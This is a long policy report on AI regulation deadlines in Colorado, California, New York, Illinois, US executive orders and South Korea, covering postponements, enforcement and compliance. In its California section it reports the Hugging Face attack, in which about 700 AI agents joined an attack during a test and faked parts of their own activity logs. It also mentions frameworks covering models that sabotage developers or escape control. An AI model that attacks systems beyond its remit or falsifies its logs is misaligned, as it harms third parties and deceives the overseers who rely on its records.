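It is less clear which companies benefit from the pause. Jones Walker and Bloomberg Government describe it as general, but Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that the motion behind the order included a promise about enforcement against xAI specifically. Other companies would take some risk by relying on the pause.

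The start of the 28 days is uncertain too. If the period began when the office adopted the rules on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file, but if it begins only when the rules become final, the deadline falls in late January or later. Moore & Van Allen also point out that xAI may not file at all. Then there would be no ruling to end the pause, and the parties would presumably have to go back to the judge.

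xAI's case is probably weaker than it was in April. The new law has no duty to prevent unintended discrimination, which was the Justice Department's main target, so the challengers may need to rewrite their complaint. But a further threat has appeared since then. Mondaq's advisory notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the lighter version.

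Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) calls 1 January 2027 the "enforcement date", although its account of the court order shows that enforcement will start later. The legal duty begins on that date, and the pause in enforcement doesn't remove all the consequences of ignoring it. On the same day, the law also cancels contract terms that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of AI, and confirms that people can sue developers and deployers under the state's older discrimination laws when AI influenced a decision. Both provisions apply without action by the attorney general.

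Enforcement may be light even after the pause. The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require less than half of one additional employee's time. The department can assign other staff, but this budget suggests that legislators did not expect many investigations.

### A bargaining device or a lesson in waiting

The first deadline was arguably useful even though no company ever had to meet it. Polis wanted a different law, and the deadline gave critics a reason to negotiate that a task force would not have given them. The negotiations eventually produced a text that nearly every legislator could support. Senate President James Coleman, one of its sponsors, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making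 Technology* (2026).

The timing supports part of this account. The work group finished its draft in March, before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not produce the compromise. According to Mondaq's advisory, the court paused enforcement because the work group's bill was likely to replace the law.

Legislators failed to reach a compromise in both the full session and the special session they had before the February 2026 deadline, and they postponed it to June 2026. They reached one under the June deadline, after the work group had brought the main interests together and the federal government had begun to attack the law. Either of those changes may have mattered more than the deadline. It is also too early to call the compromise workable, since no company has yet had to follow it and the draft rules drew hundreds of comments.

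The compromise left the people the law was meant to protect worse off. Under the original law, job applicants and borrowers would have had a right to notice and an explanation from February 2026. They will now get a weaker version of that right eleven months later. Legislators passed the new law by large majorities, but those votes don't measure what applicants and borrowers lost.

The less favourable reading is that companies learned from Colorado to wait. The legislature postponed the duties once and then dropped the most expensive ones, and the court order now gives companies a further reason to delay. In Kleit's model of regulation, companies prepare less for the next deadline once a government has granted relief from the last one.

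The incentives fit this reading well, but there is little direct evidence of what companies did. The requests for more time in October are poor evidence, because even a diligent company would struggle to adapt to detailed rules in six weeks. The state did not grant those requests, which should make the January date somewhat more credible than the two before it.

The bargaining account explains the legislators' behaviour fairly well so far, provided the effect is attributed to the second deadline rather than the first. It will be easier to judge whether companies learned to wait after 1 January. Many deployers will probably meet the duty to notify people by posting a public notice, and researchers could count those notices much as they counted training summaries in the EU.

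## California, New York and Illinois: dates for frontier developers

California's law on the largest AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), began to apply on 1 January 2026 as planned. Unlike Colorado's law, it has not been postponed or replaced. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, whose first duties begin on 1 January 2027.

All three laws cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The heaviest duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

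### What California required from 1 January 2026

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must review the framework every year. Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

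Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and give employees a way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

On 1 January, a large developer mainly needed a published framework and a channel for whistleblowers. The other duties also applied from that day, but a developer that released no model and had no serious accident that month had nothing to file until its first quarterly summary.

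California statutes usually take effect on 1 January, so legislators probably didn't choose the date by estimating how long companies needed. They did consider whether companies could comply, though, and had reason to think the main ones were ready. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces the act's finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice.

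### Who complied

Anthropic published its framework 13 days before the deadline. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. The company said much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

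Other companies started from a similar position. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies as of December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But nobody appears to have checked which of the covered companies had a framework that met the law's requirements on 1 January, so the share that complied on time is unknown.

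The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. This suggests the deadlines had some effect, though the effect of California's is hard to separate from that of the EU's. Some of the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

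Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of the changes. Across twelve revisions, those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% under a more generous test. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about those than about improvements.

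The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. They also do not measure compliance with SB 53, since some revisions came before the law applied. They do suggest that a company can give the general justification the law requires for a revision without listing each promise it has dropped.

Outsiders can't check the other filings, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little guidance on what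 developers should disclose about internal use, so the office itself may struggle to compare the summaries it receives.

At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is better evidence that the public has little information about compliance than that violations are widespread.

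### An alleged breach and an accident the law didn't cover

The first public allegation of a violation came five weeks after California's law took effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging research for models with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

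OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over the release appears to have followed.

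The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI wrote the rule it may have broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Companies are harder to fine for breaking vague promises than precise ones, which gives them some reason to be vague.

The Hugging Face attack that OpenAI disclosed in July was a more serious test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

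The law's definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The faked logs seem to fit the last category. But Mission Local explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking a cybersecurity test. On the state's interpretation, the 15 days never began, so OpenAI missed no deadline.

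Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given where and how the company chose to test its models. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. The older laws may suit Attorney General Bonta better because he wants more than a fine. He is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

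SB 53's date is therefore best classed as kept, though the public record shows no enforcement. This classification could change if the attorney general is investigating in private.

### New York prepares for January 2027

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and carried fines of up to $30 million (Mintz, 2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027. It relies on disclosure, much like California's, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

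New York has set up more offices and systems to administer and enforce its law than California did. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, runs the law. In November 2026 the state opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

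These preparations make the January date fairly believable. In Colorado, by contrast, companies were still waiting for final rules a month before their duties began. Opening the portal only weeks ahead matters little because registration is a small task. The consequences of not registering are less clear, since a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work.

### Deadlines that start with an event

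Both states set a start date and recurring deadlines. The table is based on the two guides in the National Law Review and Zhu's account of California's rule on revisions.

| What starts the deadline | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
| An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
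| Release of a new or substantially changed model | Transparency report by the release | Transparency report by the release |
| A material change to the framework | 30 days | 30 days |
| The calendar | A risk summary every three months | A risk summary within 30 days of each quarter's end |

If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027 that both laws cover, it must normally report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

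Legislators can't postpone an incident-reporting deadline the way the EU postponed its high-risk date. Companies know a fixed date well in advance and all face it on the same day, so those that aren't ready can ask for relief together, and a legislature can help all of them by changing one line of the law. An incident usually affects one company on a day nobody predicted, and the time to report it runs out long before a legislature could vote. Legislators also never reach a day when the whole industry is visibly unprepared, which is when relief is most tempting in Kydland and Prescott's argument.

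Legislatures could still give companies longer to report future incidents, or repeal the duty. Every recurring deadline also depends on a fixed date when the duty takes effect. New York's 72-hour reporting rule does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the state's legislature could have moved that date like any other.

Companies have more influence over some of these deadlines than legislators do. California lets a large developer replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by writing to the state, while New York's office must agree to the change. A company can also delay a transparency report by delaying the model's release. The delay is harmless if the danger comes from public use, but less so if it comes from testing, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

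A company could delay reporting an incident by investigating slowly. New York limits this by starting the 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if the investigation continues. It is harder to stop a company from interpreting "incident" narrowly. The EU has a similar problem, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which found that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 and suggested that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why.

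A deadline triggered by an event is hard to postpone but fairly easy to avoid if that event is narrowly defined. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Illinois and the supply of auditors

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

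The Illinois law has two start dates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), companies must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), gives only the 2028 date, so a company relying on its summary could miss the 2027 duties. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

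Legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. They also clarified who could act as an auditor. Postponing a date before a bill passes damages credibility much less than postponing it afterwards, because no company has yet spent money to meet a legal deadline.

The extra year gives auditors time to prepare, but it may not be enough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established set of rules, but no equivalent appears to exist yet for checking whether an AI developer has followed its safety framework.

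Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had asked the EU for fixed dates, argued that no credible system of independent auditors existed. The association's members include companies that would have to pay for the audits, so it has a reason to be pessimistic. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), a more neutral group, reached a related conclusion in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that California would need to strengthen its own system for evaluating and assessing AI.

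Some organisations do have relevant experience. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, which is much closer to the question OpenAI excluded. Neither the auditor nor the developer is allowed to have a financial interest in the other.

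Like the EU's high-risk date, the Illinois audit date is fixed, and meeting it depends on methods that may not be ready in time. The Illinois date has a better chance of holding because it applies to few companies and the law's reference to "best practices" may let an audit go ahead without a formal standard. A developer could then meet the deadline with a fairly weak audit. The developer only has to publish a high-level summary, so the public might not be able to tell that the audit was weak.

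### Do the dates hold only because the duties are light?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. If he is right, we can learn little about how to set dates from the fact that the law's date held. A company that already publishes a framework gains almost nothing from a postponement, so it has no reason to lobby for one.

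Good evidence supports this objection. California's legislators wrote in the act that the main companies already had frameworks, and Anthropic described the law as formalising "achievable transparency practices" that responsible labs already followed. Stricter versions tended to fail before their dates could be tested. Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and New York dropped its ban on risky releases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across several states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the strictest ones did not.

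But a modest duty can still meet resistance, which depends more on what a document reveals than on how much work it takes to prepare. The EU's duty to publish summaries of training data met resistance because the summaries, though little work, could reveal a good deal to competitors and copyright holders. A company can write a safety framework that reveals very little.

SB 53 also goes beyond voluntary practice because a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework. This matters because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development under certain conditions, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the protection is limited, since companies can rewrite their frameworks, and Anthropic keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law.

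Supporters of these laws accept that the duties are light and regard them as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues argue that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they act late. In their view, SB 53 reduces this problem by producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

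Illinois's audit requirement is the best support for this view so far. Auditors need a written framework to check a company against, and California's SB 53 had already required the largest developers to publish one. But the Illinois House passed the requirement less than five months after SB 53 took effect, before California had published any information from incident reports. Illinois legislators may have built on the documents published under SB 53, but they can hardly have relied on much evidence from the law.

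The Hugging Face attack has probably built more support for stricter rules than any filing under SB 53, but the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years.

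Both were speaking with hindsight, and SB 1047 would have needed qualified auditors sooner than Illinois does. Still, starting with disclosure has a drawback if disclosures leave out the accidents that legislators most need to know about. In February 2026, before the attack, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If they do, California could set its date after seeing whether developers in Illinois can find auditors for 2028.

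## US executive orders: dates set for government agencies

US presidents have mostly set AI deadlines for their own agencies, whereas state laws on frontier AI set them for companies. Presidents do this through executive orders, which are written instructions to the executive branch that need no vote in Congress. A missed deadline mainly hurts whoever was waiting for the work, as with the European Commission's late guidance on high-risk AI.

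### How often agencies meet their dates

Congress has also long set deadlines for agencies, usually by ordering one to write a regulation by a given date. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O’Connell, 2008) studied these deadlines using the government's regular list of planned and completed rules. It found, as cited in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), that about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline and that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days late for the most significant rules.

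Deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies with a deadline made more use of "interim final rules", which take effect before the public has the usual chance to comment. An agency can therefore meet its date by skipping a step that might have improved the rule. It may also have to take staff off other work.

A court can usually do no more than order a late agency to act by a new date, and it can rarely tell the agency what to decide.

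Atherley (2015) examined deadlines from 1995 to 2014 in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684 deadlines with usable records. Atherley counted interim final rules as successes, which was fairly generous. But agencies reported the dates themselves, and roughly 1,600 other deadlines had no usable record, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

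Agencies miss deadlines partly because Congress often asks for too much too soon. An agency takes 500 to 600 days on average to finalise a rule it has already proposed, yet many deadlines allow less than two years for the whole process. The type of work also matters. Agencies met more than 70% of the 188 deadlines that fell in 2000 but fewer than 35% of the 180 that fell in 2011. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two new laws, on health insurance and financial regulation, that required complicated rules quickly.

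Congress can also make its own deadline impossible to meet. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) gives the example of a planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Congress gave the nuclear regulator three years to process the application, then repeatedly failed to fund the work.

*A Race for the Regs* suggests that a party sets such dates to lock in its policies before it loses power. Its data show that Congress is more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. If the explanation is right, many of these dates are political, and agencies' poor record would fit the hypothesis that political dates hold less well. But the paper also argues that deadlines should work better under one-party control, because Congress and the agencies want the same things. A political date may therefore hold well enough if the people who have to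 meet it share the politics behind it.

#### Why agencies meet court-set dates more often

Atherley's other main explanation is that late agencies face few consequences. Agencies met nearly 80% of just under 600 deadlines set by courts.

A court can change an agency's priorities, as happened with one workplace rule. In 1993 a union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the federal workplace safety regulator to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous compound used in dyes. A lawsuit over the delay failed, but a second one succeeded in 2002. The regulator then agreed to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by February 2006. It met both deadlines.

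Fear of the court may be only part of the reason. The regulator had known about the problem for nine years and helped negotiate the timetable, so the dates were probably more realistic than those Congress tends to choose. More than 500 of the court-set deadlines applied to two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department. Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines from Congress, these two had the best records of meeting them, so the mix of agencies may explain some of the gap between court-set and statutory deadlines.

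Dates in executive orders have less legal force than statutory deadlines. People harmed by a missed statutory deadline can often sue, though Atherley thinks such suits are difficult. Mastrodimos explains that courts generally can't review a president's deadlines, because the law on suing agencies doesn't cover the president and executive orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights. In practice, only the White House can enforce these dates, and it can drop them at any time.

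### The first AI orders

In his first term, President Donald Trump signed two executive orders on AI, one in 2019 aimed at promoting American leadership in AI and one in 2020 on the government's own use of it. Congress passed the AI in Government Act in 2020. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how far agencies had carried out the two orders and the act. They divided the texts into 45 requirements and, in October and November 2022, searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each one. If a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

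Only about 27% of the requirements could be confirmed as carried out. Agencies had not carried out seven by their deadlines, and the status of another 26 was unclear. Many completed tasks were late. The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late, and a report on cloud computing was delayed by about as long.

Under the two orders, agencies did better on tasks with a date and a specific product than on vaguer ones. But they missed all four dated tasks in the Act, including a plan for a new AI job category in the civil service. The statute did no better than the orders, despite its stronger legal position. Four tasks are too few to support a general rule, however.

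Agencies did especially badly on tasks that applied to many of them at once. By November 2022, 18 months after the due date, only 5 of the 41 agencies likely required to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so. The Energy Department's plan consisted of the word "None" in every section. Of 220 agencies that may have been required to publish a list of their AI uses, 76% had not. Some of them may have had nothing to list, but nearly half of the agencies known to use AI had not published a list either.

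Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of technical staff and committed leaders, along with vague instructions. For example, the White House had never made clear which agencies had to produce a plan. The researchers couldn't see agencies' internal work, so the 27% probably understates what agencies did. But the plans and lists were supposed to be public, so a missing one is good evidence that the agency hadn't done what the order required.

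### Order 14110: dates kept, then cancelled

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Many of its tasks had deadlines counted in days from the signing. A public tracker by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists each task with its due date and the evidence that the agency had done it.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require developers of powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the department set another threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. By the same date, the department had to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. NIST, the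 federal standards agency, had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines on *red-teaming*, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws.

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed, on schedule, all of the more than 100 tasks due in the first year. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, supports a small part of this claim. According to Longterm Wiki's *GAO*, the review found that agencies had fully met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined, which were due by March 2024.

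The Stanford researchers, who last updated the tracker's findings in June 2024, marked a task as done only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's own announcements. The White House listed the reporting duty for developers as complete on 29 January 2024, but the researchers marked it "in progress". The Commerce Secretary had confirmed that the department was using its powers to collect the reports, but the department had not disclosed which companies had to file them. Both assessments could be correct, because the department may have imposed the duty on time even though outsiders could not tell whether anyone complied.

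The wording of some tasks also made their deadlines easier to meet. The Commerce Department only had to *propose* the rule on cloud companies, and a proposed rule is not binding until an agency makes it final.

Agencies probably did better than under the earlier orders, though the two records are hard to compare. Lawrence and colleagues relied on public evidence, while the White House had access to agencies' internal reports. Attention from the White House may explain part of the improvement. The White House published progress reports in January, March, April, July and October 2024, so an agency that fell behind risked embarrassment every few months.

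Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reports agencies had published still existed, but the president no longer required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers. A company that set up a reporting process in January 2024 needed it for less than a year.

### Order 14365: dates missed while the order stood

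Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from passing AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump ordered agencies to prepare lawsuits, funding conditions and arguments for *pre-emption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes the tasks. A Washington Legal Foundation blog article (WLF, 2026) gives their status on 22 June 2026. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) covers a later Federal Trade Commission (FTC) document.

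| Agency | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Explain which states would lose certain broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 22 June |
| FTC | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, 112 days late |
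| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI | 90 days after the Commerce list | The 90 days had not begun on 22 June |

The only agency that met its deadline had a simple administrative task. In late April, *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios) reported that all three products due on 11 March were still missing. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that the agency's statement would come out "very soon", but it took more than two months.

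When the FTC did publish, it issued only a proposal and invited comments until 31 July. Under the legal theory it had to develop, some state laws force companies to deceive people. For example, if a state makes a developer adjust a model's accurate answers so that results are less unequal between groups, the theory is that the adjusted answers mislead consumers, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

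Moriarty thinks the FTC made no serious argument for pre-emption, although the president had ordered it to make one. By then Colorado had also replaced the law that the order singled out. In early August, Noble and Tsukayama were still urging the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that a government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (*EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026).

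The FCC's 90 days were to begin when the Commerce Department published its list. There was no latest date, so the department could delay the FCC indefinitely by not publishing it. The European Commission's proposed trigger for high-risk AI would have avoided this because it had a latest date.

The missing list delayed the Justice Department less than lawyers had expected. In April, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado without the list. In March, Mondaq (2026) had reported that the task force had not challenged any state law and was presumably waiting for the list.

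#### Why the agencies were late

Axios points out that agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court. Some experts doubted that this was possible at all. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the plan relied on "faulty legal theories". He also doubted that the administration could attach new conditions to broadband money on its own, since Congress had created the programme. About $21 billion was at stake, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).

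Politics may have slowed the Commerce Department as well. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* argues that agencies time their rules based on both political feasibility and their own capacity. A public list of onerous laws might have had to name Republican states. In February the White House had opposed a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah, but it did so privately. This explanation for the delay is a guess, since no official appears to have given it.

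States kept passing AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new ones by 1 July, from more than half of the states. The missed deadlines can't explain all of this. Roll Call reported in February, before the March deadlines, that supporters of regulation in Colorado, California and Texas already intended to carry on.

### A date for Congress

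On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for a national AI law that would override many state laws. According to Proskauer (2026), the White House called on Congress to pass the law by the end of the year. The president can't require Congress to legislate, so the date wasn't binding. It fit the legislative calendar, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

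An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft that followed much of the White House's policy but differed in several important ways.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state rules on how companies develop AI models, but it would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Congress would have to renew the override by the end of that period or let states regulate model development again.

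A House commission on AI objected even to this draft, replying that it could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue". Its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, rejected any attempt to override state laws. In late June, WLF described Congress as gridlocked. In November, New York and Colorado were still preparing to apply their own laws from January 2027, so Congress had not yet overridden those laws.

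### Whether companies could rely on the dates

A company deciding whether to prepare for a duty needs to know if it will start on time and if it will last. Agencies' punctuality under Order 14110 was good evidence that duties would start on time, but companies could infer very little from it about how long they would last. That depended on who won the presidential election about a year after Biden signed the order.

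Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders were still in force under Biden in late 2022, but there was little public evidence that agencies had carried them out. Agencies did more under Order 14110, but it lasted less than 15 months. For an order to be credible over several years, agencies have to carry it out and the next president has to keep it.

Requirements set by statute or regulation last longer than those set by executive order. Congress wrote agencies' duty to list their AI uses into a defence act for 2023, which no president can revoke alone. Agencies can also set deadlines for themselves by regulation. Mastrodimos finds that most courts enforce these deadlines, and argues that agencies adopt them partly to bind their successors and to convince companies that they will act.

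But regulations take so long that a president who wants a date to outlast the term has to start early. The Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule in January 2024, and at the average pace it would have finished the rule in the summer of 2025, months after Biden left office.

The two orders offer modest support for the idea that deadlines based on readiness hold better. Neither president appears to have published an estimate of how long agencies needed. But Biden's order allowed three times as long for the red-teaming guidelines as for proposing a rule, which suggests that someone had considered the work involved. Trump's order allowed the same 90 days for a list of state laws, a funding policy and an untested legal theory. Biden's agencies also had easier tasks and more frequent progress checks, so the comparison is weak evidence. The next president revoked Biden's order, Order 14110,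 despite its realistic timetable.

Order 14365 matters to companies mostly because it affects how likely they think state deadlines are to hold. In the hypothetical example of a firm's choice, a firm facing a possible repeal should prepare if the date is at least 40% likely to hold. Suppose the firm thinks a state's date is 80% likely to hold without federal interference, and that an override would work like a repeal. A 50% chance of an override would lower the 80% to 40%, so the firm should prepare unless it thinks an override is more likely than that.

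When the March deadlines passed with nothing published, a company had reason to think a federal override of state law was less likely, which could have made state deadlines more credible. But that reasoning would have misled a company in Colorado, because the lawsuit that paused enforcement there didn't depend on any of the unpublished documents.

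## South Korea and China: postponed fines, and a standard issued with the rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned, but the government suspended fines for at least a year. This gap between duties and enforcement was deliberate, unlike the one in Colorado, where companies' duties begin in January 2027 but a lawsuit currently prevents the attorney general from enforcing them. China published its rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, together with the technical standard that firms needed in order to comply. Both applied from 1 September 2025.

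### Korea's decree came 29 days before the duties

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. It took effect a year and a day later. There is little sign that anyone based this interval on an estimate of how long companies needed. In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) suggests that politicians wanted to be at the forefront after Seoul hosted an AI summit in 2024. But Mok wrote this after the Act took effect, and a deputy minister denied that the aim was to boast of being first.

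The Act left the government to set much of the detail in a regulation called an enforcement decree. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) and *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) give the main dates.

| Date | Step by the Ministry of Science and ICT | Time left before the duties |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Its own target for a draft decree, which it missed | Nearly 7 months |
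| 8 September 2025 | First draft | 4½ months |
| 12 November 2025 | Formal draft, open for comment for 40 days | 10 weeks |
| 24 December 2025 | Announcement that it would keep the draft largely unchanged | 29 days |

The ministry made the December announcement about two days after the comment period ended, so late comments are unlikely to have had much influence. It refused requests to suspend the duties themselves. At least one legislator had proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, and Lee treats the suspension of fines as the government's answer to such requests.

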